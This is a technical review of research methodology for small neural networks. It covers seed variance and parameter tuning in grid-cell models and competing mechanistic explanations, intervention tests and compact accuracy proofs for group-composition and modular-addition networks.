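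When a researcher tests a result on randomly chosen settings, how often it appears depends on how the values are drawn. Suppose learning rates range from 0.0001 to 0.1. Drawing them evenly puts 90% of the runs above 0.01, while drawing them evenly on a logarithmic scale puts a third of them there. A pattern that needs a low learning rate would therefore look rare with even sampling and common with logarithmic sampling. Random runs also seldom differ in only one setting, so explaining a particular failure requires further runs that change one setting at a time.

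### A thousand settings with one seed each

Wang and colleagues tested a model in which grid cells and place cells develop together. Their network has 2,048 units and learns to predict what an animal will sense next from noisy, partly masked sensory input. They tried ten values each for the noise, the share of the input that was masked and the rate at which activity decays, and trained one network for each of the 1,000 combinations, each with a different seed. Units resembling place cells appeared at almost all settings. Grid-like units were more common with more noise and did not appear when too much of the input was masked.

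The design reveals broad trends like these well, because the average for each noise level covers 100 networks and differences between seeds largely cancel out. But the design can't show whether a particular network lacks grid cells because of its settings or its seed, since networks with neighbouring settings also differ in seed.

How much this matters depends on how much results vary between seeds, which Wang and colleagues measured separately by training ten networks with their standard settings. The networks had an average of 299.4 place-like units (standard deviation 4.9) and 30.0 grid-like units (standard deviation 19.2). One seed is therefore nearly as good as ten for counting place-like units, but two runs with identical settings would typically differ by about 20 grid-like units, and could easily differ by 50. An average over 100 runs with that spread would be accurate to within about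 4 units.

These figures may not apply to the 1,000 networks. The search covered noise levels only from 0 to 0.45, but the standard level is 0.8, so the search left out the standard model it was meant to test. It also used a grid score threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.3. In the network that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, lowering the threshold raised the number of grid-like units from 58 to 542. Their claim that the two cell types coexist robustly across the search therefore relies on a much looser definition of a grid cell.

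The spread between seeds also makes the tests of single components harder to interpret. Real neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, and removing this constraint from the network reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. But 58 is well above the ten-seed average of 30.0, so some of the drop may be due to chance. If both counts come from single runs, the gap of 55 is less than three times the typical random difference between two runs. Training ten networks without the constraint would show how much of the drop came from removing it.

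Wang and colleagues could have separated the two influences across the whole search with the same number of runs. If the effects of settings and seed simply add, the variance among single runs is

*V* = *V*_settings + *V*_seed

and one run per combination reveals only the sum, unless the researcher assumes that results change smoothly from one combination to the next. Two seeds for each of 500 combinations would reveal both parts, because half the average squared difference between paired runs estimates *V*_seed. The price is a coarser search. A reasonable compromise is to search widely with single seeds and then repeat a sample of the combinations, including some that appeared to fail.

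### Special settings and tuned settings

A finding that needs special settings can still be sound, since many real phenomena occur only under narrow conditions, and a claim that names those conditions is true wherever they hold. But a network's agreement with the expected answer is weaker evidence if the researcher adjusted the settings until that answer appeared. Both approaches may produce the same network, in which case examining its weights can't show how the settings were chosen.

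Suppose a meaningless pattern passes the test for grid cells in 1% of networks. A researcher who tries up to 300 settings, stopping at the first success, has a 95% chance of finding one. False positives are a real risk here, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of their difference-of-Gaussians networks had grid scores no better than those of smoothed random noise. Even a genuine hexagonal pattern is much weaker evidence that the task explains it if the researcher chose the output encoding because it produces hexagons.

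Schaeffer and colleagues say they object to this, not to tuning as such. The difference of softmaxes doesn't improve position tracking and doesn't resemble real place cells, so they see no reason to choose it other than the grids it produces. In comments on the 2026 review, the *eLife* reviewer raised a related objection, that a model used to find the function of grid cells and the right parameters at the same time is biased towards parameters that give the desired answer. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they never found this so damning, because it only means that the theory is correct within a certain range of parameters. They recommend that researchers search the parameters and state how the results limit their claims.

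Their reply is enough to defend the claim that a network with these settings develops grid cells, but not the claim that the task produces them. That claim requires settings chosen for other reasons, such as task performance or measurements from real brains. A researcher can also check properties that played no part in the tuning. For example, real grid cells form several modules with different spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the encoding that produces grids but varied its width, almost every run had a single module, and the width of the targets set its spacing.

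## Checking the proposed algorithm against the network's weights

Researchers can misunderstand what a network does with a pattern even if the pattern appears in every training run and at every setting. To check their interpretation, they have to compare the algorithm they propose with the network's weights. In 2023 and 2024, three research groups did this for the same task and the same kind of small network, and each reached a different conclusion. The first two relied on ablations and causal interventions. The third added a stricter test, which uses the explanation to derive a guarantee about the network's accuracy.

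### Permutations, cosets and matrices

The task is to compose permutations of five objects, but three objects are enough to show the ideas. A permutation is a rearrangement, and three objects in a row have six permutations. Three digits describe each one by giving the new places of the objects in places 1, 2 and 3. For example, 213 swaps the first two objects and leaves the third where it is. Composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Carrying out 132 and then 213 moves the first object to place 2, the second to place 3 and the third to place 1, so the result is 231. The opposite order gives 312.

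One way to break up the problem is to follow a single object. The six permutations fall into three pairs according to where they move the third object:

| New place of the third object | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 123, 213 |
| 2 | 132, 312 |
| 1 | 231, 321 |

The permutations in the top row form a subgroup, so composing any two of them gives another permutation in that row. Composing every member of a subgroup with some fixed permutation produces a coset, and the three rows are the cosets of this subgroup. Suppose *y* moves the third object to place 1, and *x* moves whatever is in place 1 to place 2. Then *xy* (*y* first, *x* second) moves the third object to place 2. Knowing one coset for *y* and one for *x* can therefore show where *xy* moves one object, and enough such facts identify *xy*.

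Another way is to turn composition into arithmetic. If the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a flip or a turn of the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix (a grid of four numbers) describes each of these motions. Multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined motion. Mathematicians call a set of matrices with this property a representation. The trace of a matrix, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is highest when the motion changes nothing:

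| Permutations | Motion of the triangle | Trace | Objects that stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | None | 2 | 3 |
| 132, 213, 321 | Flip | 0 | 1 |
| 231, 312 | A third of a turn | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the number of objects that stay in place. This also holds for the "standard" representation of the permutations of five objects, whose 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five equidistant points in four-dimensional space. These permutations also have a simpler representation, the sign, which is 1 for a permutation made up of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

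Five objects have 120 permutations, which form 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives *x* and *y* as arbitrary labels and gives every possible answer *z* a score:

score(*z*) = *c*(*z*) + Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*z*) ReLU(*l*ᵢ(*x*) + *r*ᵢ(*y*))

Each of the network's 128 hidden neurons amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, and explaining the network means explaining these lists. The neuron adds its number for *x* to its number for *y*, and the function ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. The result is multiplied by *u*ᵢ(*z*), the neuron's number for answer *z*, and raises or lowers that answer's score. The term *c*(*z*) is a constant for each answer.

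### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*), multiplies them to get ρ(*xy*), and gives each answer the score

tr(ρ(*xy*) ρ(*z*⁻¹))

where tr is the trace and *z*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *z*. If *z* is the right answer, *z*⁻¹ followed by *xy* changes nothing, so the trace is at its highest. In the example with three objects, the correct answer 231 scores 2, the three flips score 0 and the other two permutations score −1. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm for addition modulo 113 is a special case in which all the matrices are rotations.

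The detailed evidence came from one network. The traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores. The numbers for *x*, *y* and *z* were almost entirely weighted sums of the entries in the matrices of these two representations. Seven neurons used only the sign representation, 119 used only the standard representation, and the other two were always off. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the 4 × 4 matrix for *xy* almost exactly from the neurons' activity.

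They then altered the neurons' activity and measured the loss, which is near 0 when a network is confidently right and about 4.8 when it guesses evenly among 120 answers. Before any changes, the loss was about 0.000002. Removing the part of the activity that matched the standard matrix for *xy* raised it to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched only *x* or only *y* made no difference. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%.

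These results show that the network contains the information in the matrices and depends on it, but not that it multiplies matrices. Every entry of the standard matrix for *xy* is a weighted sum of 25 yes-or-no facts, such as whether *xy* moves the fifth object to place 1. A network that worked out those facts in some other way would also contain the information in the matrix, and removing it would be just as damaging. The proposal also left out how neurons that can only add two numbers and replace negative totals with zero would multiply two matrices.

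### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks on the same task with the same architecture. They confirmed that the weights concentrate on a few representations and that the scores follow the traces. But they found no evidence that the network looks up matrices or multiplies them, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

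What they noticed instead was that most neurons' numbers for *x* or *y* took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To measure this, they divided the variation within cosets by the total variation:

*C*(*f*) = Σ Var(*f* within a coset) / Var(*f*)

The sum is over all the cosets of a subgroup, and *C* is near zero if the list *f* is constant within each coset. The group of permutations of five objects has 156 subgroups, few enough to try them all for every neuron. In these networks and another 100 trained on six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons had a *C* below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those had a *C* below 0.000001.

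Stander and colleagues give an example of how such a neuron could work. It responds to whether *xy* moves the fifth object to place 1:

| Place *j* | Number for *x* if it moves *j* to place 1 | Number for *y* if it moves the fifth object to *j* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If *y* moves the fifth object to place 2 and *x* moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. The total is zero in the five cases where the places match, and positive or negative in the other 20. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the neuron responds in ten of the 25 cases, and only when *xy* doesn't move the fifth object to place 1. It lowers the score of every answer that does move it there. A second neuron with the opposite signs covers the other ten cases. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can eliminate every wrong answer.

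Counting shared cosets would also explain the traces. The trace for applying *xy* and then undoing *z* is one less than the number of objects that *xy* and *z* move to the same place. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore give scores that follow the traces, even if it never multiplies a matrix. Both explanations predict this pattern, so finding it doesn't show which is correct.

Stander and colleagues also had evidence suggesting that the networks were organized by coset rather than by representation. Neurons associated with the same coset had similar effects on the answers, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though these neurons often shared a representation.

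Their ablations were less informative. When they removed every neuron with a *C* of 1 or more, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. But this removed fewer than 1% of all neurons, about one per network, so accuracy could hardly have fallen much. A threshold of 0.00001 was a harder test. It removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three-quarters of the networks kept perfect accuracy. This shows that the neurons with the clearest coset pattern are enough to do the task. It is little evidence of how they do it, because the same neurons also concentrate on representations, and Chughtai and colleagues would have expected the same result.

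### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues considered ablations and correlations insufficient and designed causal interventions to test particular features of the coset explanation. They swapped the network's internal tables for *x* and *y*, which should hold different kinds of coset. They flipped the signs of the numbers for *x*, for *y* or for both, since only flipping both would preserve the zero totals. They replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help because neurons could then also respond to negative totals. Finally, they added random noise with a mean of 1 or −1, of which the positive noise should do more harm because it activates neurons that should be inactive.

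Every prediction came true. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is a prime number, its only subgroups are the whole set and the one containing just 0, so there are no cosets that could help. These are the average accuracies over 128 networks for each task:

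| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the tables for *x* and *y* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign for *x* only | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign for *y* only | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

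The absolute value also reduced the loss, from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth for permutations and from 0.071 to 0.0045 for addition. The addition networks were more sensitive to noise, perhaps because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time, but every intervention changed the results in the same direction.

Most of these outcomes have simple causes that don't involve cosets. Exchanging the tables breaks any network in which each table fits only its own half of the next layer. This happened even with addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The results for flipping both signs and for the absolute value both follow from one identity:

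ReLU(*s*) = *s*/2 + |*s*|/2

If the *s*/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, only the |*s*|/2 parts affect the answer. Flipping both signs then changes nothing, and using the absolute value doubles the differences between the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Wu and colleagues found that the *s*/2 parts do cancel in the circuits they identified. Both interventions therefore largely test for this cancellation, which can also occur in networks without cosets.

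*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks for modular addition use "approximate cosets", so the interventions might be detecting something that both kinds of network share. Even so, the interventions wouldn't confirm the exact cosets that Stander and colleagues described.

Most of the interventions in the table tested only whether accuracy would fall sharply or stay high, and many different algorithms could explain either result. The interventions would have been more informative if they had tested for specific wrong answers that few other algorithms would give, as in the example of overwriting the sum stored in a modulo-5 adder.

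### What both explanations missed

*Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026), a study of infinite groups, observes that in earlier work on finite groups the solution was already well known, and interpretability research supplied evidence that the network had learned it. Researchers who already know a solution may be tempted to stop checking once the weights resemble it. Wu and colleagues accepted Chughtai and colleagues' finding that each neuron uses weighted sums of matrix entries, and investigated which sums the neurons use.

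The answer involves a small set of points that the matrices only ever rearrange, such as the three corners of the triangle or the five evenly spaced points of the standard representation. Wherever a flip or turn moves one corner, it lands on another corner or stays where it is. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. Each neuron belongs to a pair of its points, *b* and *b*′, and together the neurons compute

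score(*z*) = −Σ *b*ᵀρ(*z*)*b*′ ReLU(*b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀρ(*y*)*b*′)

where the sum runs over every pair, and *a* is a direction that all the neurons share. (The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product gives a single number.)

With three objects, this works as follows. Choose the direction *a* so that the three corners lie at 1, 0 and −1 along it. There are nine neurons, one for each combination of an object and a place it could move to. The neuron for "object 3 to place 2" finds which object *x* moves to place 2 and where *y* moves object 3, and subtracts the second position from the first. For *x* = 213 and *y* = 132, that is 1 − 0 = 1. Only two other neurons respond: "object 2 to place 1", also with 1, and "object 2 to place 2", with 2. Each active neuron subtracts its activity from the score of every answer that makes its move and adds half its activity to the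 score of every other answer:

| Answer | Moves that count against it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | None | 2 |
| 213 | Object 2 to place 1 | 0.5 |
| 132 | Object 3 to place 2 | 0.5 |
| 123 | Object 2 to place 2 | −1 |
| 321 | Object 2 to place 2 | −1 |
| 312 | Object 2 to place 1, object 3 to place 2 | −1 |

The right answer, 231, is the only one whose score no neuron lowers. Other inputs produce the same nine differences in different neurons, so the right answer always scores 2 and leads by 1.5. This symmetry is the main thing the earlier explanations lacked. It requires all the neurons to use the same positions along *a*, and every pair of points to have a neuron (or several with the same combined strength).

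The new explanation accounts for what both earlier groups observed. A neuron's numbers for *x* are weighted sums of the entries of ρ(*x*), the pattern Chughtai and colleagues reported. These numbers are also constant on cosets, each made up of all the permutations that move the same object to a given place. Wu and colleagues proved that any list of numbers with both properties must come from a ρ-set. They also concluded that coset patterns alone can't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, since a list that is constant on cosets can mix several.

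The explanation may also account for Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and at least 100 for the other. This difference fits the observed frequencies well, but Wu and colleagues knew those frequencies beforehand, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

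### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced using networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove it is accurate without trying every input.

The researchers first label each neuron with its representation, its two points and the direction *a*. A program uses the labels to build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the idealized network's margin *M*, the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong one. By symmetry the lead is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so checking one is enough.

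The program next works out how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. For each input pair, it calculates a number *L*(*x*, *y*) that is at least as large as two errors put together: the largest error in any answer's score, and the amount by which the right answer's score falls short of its ideal value. The real network's lead over any wrong answer *z* then satisfies

score(*xy*) − score(*z*) ≥ *M* − *L*(*x*, *y*)

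If *M* is larger than *L*(*x*, *y*), the real network must get that pair right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. If the margin is 1.5, as in the example above, an *L* of 0.4 would guarantee the right answer. The network might still be right with an *L* of 1.6, but this would not be guaranteed.

A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If the labels are wrong, the idealized network will differ greatly from the real one or have a small margin, and the guarantee will be low. Because every guarantee is valid on its own, researchers can try several sets of labels and keep the best, whereas choosing the best of several training runs would inflate a success rate. Wu and colleagues chose among several sets of labels because the automatic step that groups neurons by their points was fragile.

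The proof also has to be shorter than a complete check, since running the network on every pair gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. The number of steps in a complete check is proportional to the number of neurons times the cube of the number of permutations, or 128 × 120³ ≈ 221 million. The proof bounds the possible error using the overall size of the differences in the weights, instead of calculating all 120 scores for every pair. This reduces the number of steps to one proportional to 128 × 120² ≈ 1.8 million. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that shortcuts that make the proof shorter usually make the guarantee weaker.

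### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different initial weights, all on the same 40% of the pairs. The average accuracy over all pairs was 100%. These are the results of the three ways of checking it:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | – |

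Few of the networks had a guarantee near the average of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them and zero for most of the others, and 45 networks received at least 95%. If these runs are typical, the 95% interval for the share of networks with a guarantee of at least 95% is 36% to 55%, but this applies only to new initial weights with the same training pairs. The measured saving in time was about threefold, compared with the 120-fold saving implied by the count of steps, and it excludes the time spent finding the labels.

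Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did depart from the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one direction *a*. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. In total, 45 networks had one of these faults. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall average. Among those 55, the idealized network always had a lower loss than the real one, so the parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out appear to be noise.

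All 100 networks used single representations and had the coset pattern. A researcher who checked only those two properties would have concluded that every network worked the same way. The attempt to prove the networks' accuracy showed that nearly half of them didn't fit the explanation.

The explanation fit fewer of the networks trained on some other groups. When Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of four objects, 48 did not match it. Of 100 networks trained on the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, 78 did not match it. In both cases, the proof still gave useful guarantees for some of the networks.

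### Weighing interventions against guarantees

Passing a test supports an explanation only to the extent that other explanations would have failed it. The interventions on permutation networks could have refuted the coset explanation, for instance if flipping both signs had destroyed accuracy. But networks without cosets respond in much the same way, so passing these tests barely favours cosets over the alternatives. A vague or needlessly complicated explanation can also pass intervention tests, because they don't measure how much it simplifies the network.

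Guarantees, by contrast, are better at confirming a proposed algorithm than at refuting it. A short proof that guarantees close to the true accuracy is hard to obtain unless the weights have the proposed structure. A guarantee of zero is much less informative, because a person has to translate the explanation into a proof and may do it badly.

The coset explanation's zero shows that the explanation is incomplete as Wu and colleagues formalized it, but doesn't refute the observation that neurons respond to cosets. The explanation requires the totals for *x* and *y* to be zero when *xy* is in the right coset, but it doesn't specify how large they should be otherwise or exactly how each neuron should change the scores, and it doesn't mention the constant *c*(*z*). The proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without the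 constant, to give the coset explanation a better chance, and still got no useful guarantee. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They were also testing a rival explanation, and someone who favoured the coset explanation might have found a better proof.

Even a good guarantee covers only one network at a time, and only the property in the proof. Wu and colleagues also tried to prove bounds on the loss, which would show how confident the networks are, but got no meaningful ones. A network with guaranteed 100% accuracy can still contain other processes, as long as their effect on the scores is smaller than the margin. Nor does the guarantee settle which description of the weights is best. "Eliminating answers by coset" and "projecting a ρ-set" can describe the same neuron, and the second led to a guarantee because it was more specific.

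### Theory and larger networks

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later showed why training might produce some of this structure. The paper studied a similar network that squares each neuron's total instead of applying ReLU. It proved that each neuron almost certainly ends up with a single representation in an idealized form of training that starts with very small scores and uses every input pair. Each of the three matrices that describe the neuron's weights then has rank one (it is the product of one column and one row of numbers) and is proportional to a product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had found the same relationship between the matrices in their trained networks.

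In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) construct similar solutions for sequences of two or more permutations. They consider the simple form of their matrices essentially equivalent to the main claim about ρ-sets. That seems too generous, because a matrix can have this form without its column or row coming from a set of points that the representation rearranges. The theorem by He and colleagues doesn't require such a set either. Both results support the description of single neurons better than the description of how the neurons work together, where nearly half of the 100 networks departed from the explanation.

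It is also unclear whether compact proofs can work for much larger networks. Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity in several of a network's layers into a shared set of features. On a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful limits on the error within single layers, but the limits for all the layers combined were too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

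## Whether separate runs learn the same algorithm

Whether networks from separate runs count as having learned the same algorithm depends on how detailed the comparison is. The same is true of ordinary programs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* gives the example of breadth-first search, which explores a map by visiting every neighbour of the starting point, then every neighbour of those, and so on. Two programs can both perform breadth-first search even if one uses a linked list and the other a queue, and their machine code differs.

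*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two extremes in comparing networks. A description that includes every weight matches only networks with identical weights, while one that covers only the outputs matches every network with the same outputs. A claim that separate runs learn the same algorithm is therefore incomplete until it specifies what has to match.

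### Same circles, different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues repeated their experiment on addition modulo 113 with four more seeds. All five networks placed the numbers on circles, but the circles had different frequencies (the number of times the points go round):

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
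| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Only three frequencies appear in more than one run, about as many as random draws from the 56 available frequencies would produce. In each of the four new runs, removing the listed frequencies from the scores made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing all the others reduced the loss.

Changing the frequency only changes the order of the numbers on the circle. In addition modulo 5, frequency 1 gives the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and frequency 2 gives 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. In the second order, 3 is one step from 0 and 4 is three steps from 0. Adding these gives four steps, which leads to 2, the right answer for 3 + 4. The five runs can therefore reasonably be said to have learned the same algorithm, provided the claim is about how a network uses its circles and not which ones it uses.

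The number of circles can also change during training. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53 and identified in each a small set of directions in the internal activity that was necessary and sufficient for the right answers. Adding 1 to an input acted on those directions as a set of rotations, one for each circle. All three networks used rotations, though not the same ones. Schiffman then trained the networks ten times as long with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of directions rose from about 15 to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Both stayed much lower when Schiffman switched the penalty off.

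Weight decay has this effect because it penalizes the squares of the weights. One circle with a strength of 1 adds a penalty of 1, whereas ten circles with a strength of 0.1 each add a total of only 0.1. Two runs may therefore differ in their number of circles just because one researcher stopped training earlier.

### Adding angles or adding vectors

A more substantial disagreement concerns how the network combines the two numbers once they are on a circle. For a circle of frequency *k*, the number *a* is at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *p* is the modulus. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds the two angles, using the identities

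cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

score(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is highest when *c* is right, and adds up the scores from all its circles. Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the Clock. They found that some networks instead used a procedure they called the Pizza, which takes the average of the two points:

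½(**E**ₐ + **E**_b) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

Here **E**ₐ and **E**_b are the points for *a* and *b*. The score becomes

score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A clock face shows the difference. To add 1 and 3, the Clock adds their angles, 30 and 90 degrees, and gets 120 degrees, the position of the 4. The Pizza takes the point halfway between 1 and 3, which lies in the direction of the 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also add to 4, and their halfway point lies in the direction of the 8. All pairs with the answer 4 have halfway points on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to identify the line. This fails for 5 and 11 because they are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line.

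The extra factor in the Pizza's score reflects this weakness. It is 0.87 for the pair 1 and 3 but 0 for the pair 5 and 11, whereas the Clock gives every right answer a score of 1. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores, so the network needs circles of other frequencies to add them correctly.

The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU layers can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a transformer with normal attention to one with constant attention, which always gives both inputs equal weight. Both models added perfectly modulo 59.

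Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the procedures apart. Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The responses are the same if the network simply adds the vectors. Gradient symmetry was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the one with normal attention. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on *a* − *b*, as it does in the Pizza. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with normal attention. When the researchers removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy for certain values of *a* − *b* fell to zero, as the Pizza's formula predicts.

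To find out where networks switch from one procedure to the other, they mixed the two kinds of attention:

*M*′ = α*M* + (1 − α)*J*

where *M* is normal attention, *J* is constant attention and α is a random number between 0 and 1 for each run. Low values of α led to the Pizza and high values to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, α had to be higher before the Clock appeared. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues even found a Pizza in a very wide network with fully normal attention. In another network with normal attention, a pattern resembling the Pizza's appeared early in training and then faded.

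These results describe a minority of the runs. Zhong and colleagues excluded networks that got any held-out pair wrong. Of the rest, 34.31% of one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers had clear circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Some of these networks may have used circles too, because the test for circles required each of the four largest components of the number vectors to be close to a single wave. A network that mixed two frequencies in one of those components would fail it.

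Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network trained with weight decay that generalized had learned some variation of the Clock. But in one-layer networks trained on different shares of the data, the Clock's formula explained between 63.9% and 99.0% of the variation in the scores, so a network at the low end could have learned a different procedure.

### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that leave the same remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 in both cosets.

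Even with a prime modulus, which has no useful cosets, a neuron that follows a wave still responds most strongly to the numbers near the wave's peak, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and a few of them together are enough to identify it. McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many. If a network uses *m* random frequencies for addition modulo *n*, the right answer's score exceeds all the others by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, provided that

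*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 or 113, eight for 1,000 and 14 for a million. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer that don't learn their own vectors for the numbers are an exception. They use about *n*/2 frequencies, nearly all that exist.

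The abstract algorithm does not specify how a network combines its two inputs, so evidence for it is compatible with a real difference between the Clock and the Pizza. Such evidence also does not show that training has to find this kind of solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that earlier work showed that waves can represent modular addition but did not fully explain why training produces them.

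Other researchers have partly confirmed McCracken and colleagues' model. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks in which each neuron follows one wave for *a*, one for *b* and one for the answer. Each wave's phase sets where it peaks, and the answer's phase is the sum of the other two, as in the model. But the input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to smooth curves. Researchers would therefore find the same algorithm in both sets of networks if they compared phases, but not if they compared exact weights.

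### The case against two separate algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the networks Zhong and colleagues classified as Clocks work in essentially the same way as the Pizzas, so they are no longer a counterexample to universality.

The argument starts from a simple model of a neuron in the first ReLU layer. Before ReLU, the neuron's value is

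*N*(*a*, *b*) = cos(θₐ + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases. If the two phases are equal, the neuron responds most strongly when *a* and *b* are the same number, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the phases aligned. The formula then becomes

*N*(*a*, *b*) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The brackets contain the two coordinates of the vector sum, so a group of aligned neurons with the same frequency carries only the information that the Pizza uses. If the phases aren't aligned, the group carries all four coordinates of the two points. The products that the Clock uses don't appear in either case.

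Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues turned this into a theorem, which assumes that every neuron fits the simple model, that the group has at least two neurons, and that the phases for *a* and *b* come from the same continuous distribution. To look for the predicted shapes in trained networks, they downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each type, and examined one frequency in each. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation between neurons, and the points for all the input pairs formed a disc, as vector addition predicts.

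They also trained new networks of four types: the two kinds of transformer, a network that adds the number vectors before a ReLU layer, and one that places them side by side. To measure alignment, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated each neuron most and its distance from the line *a* = *b*. These pairs were mostly on or near the line in every type except the side-by-side network.

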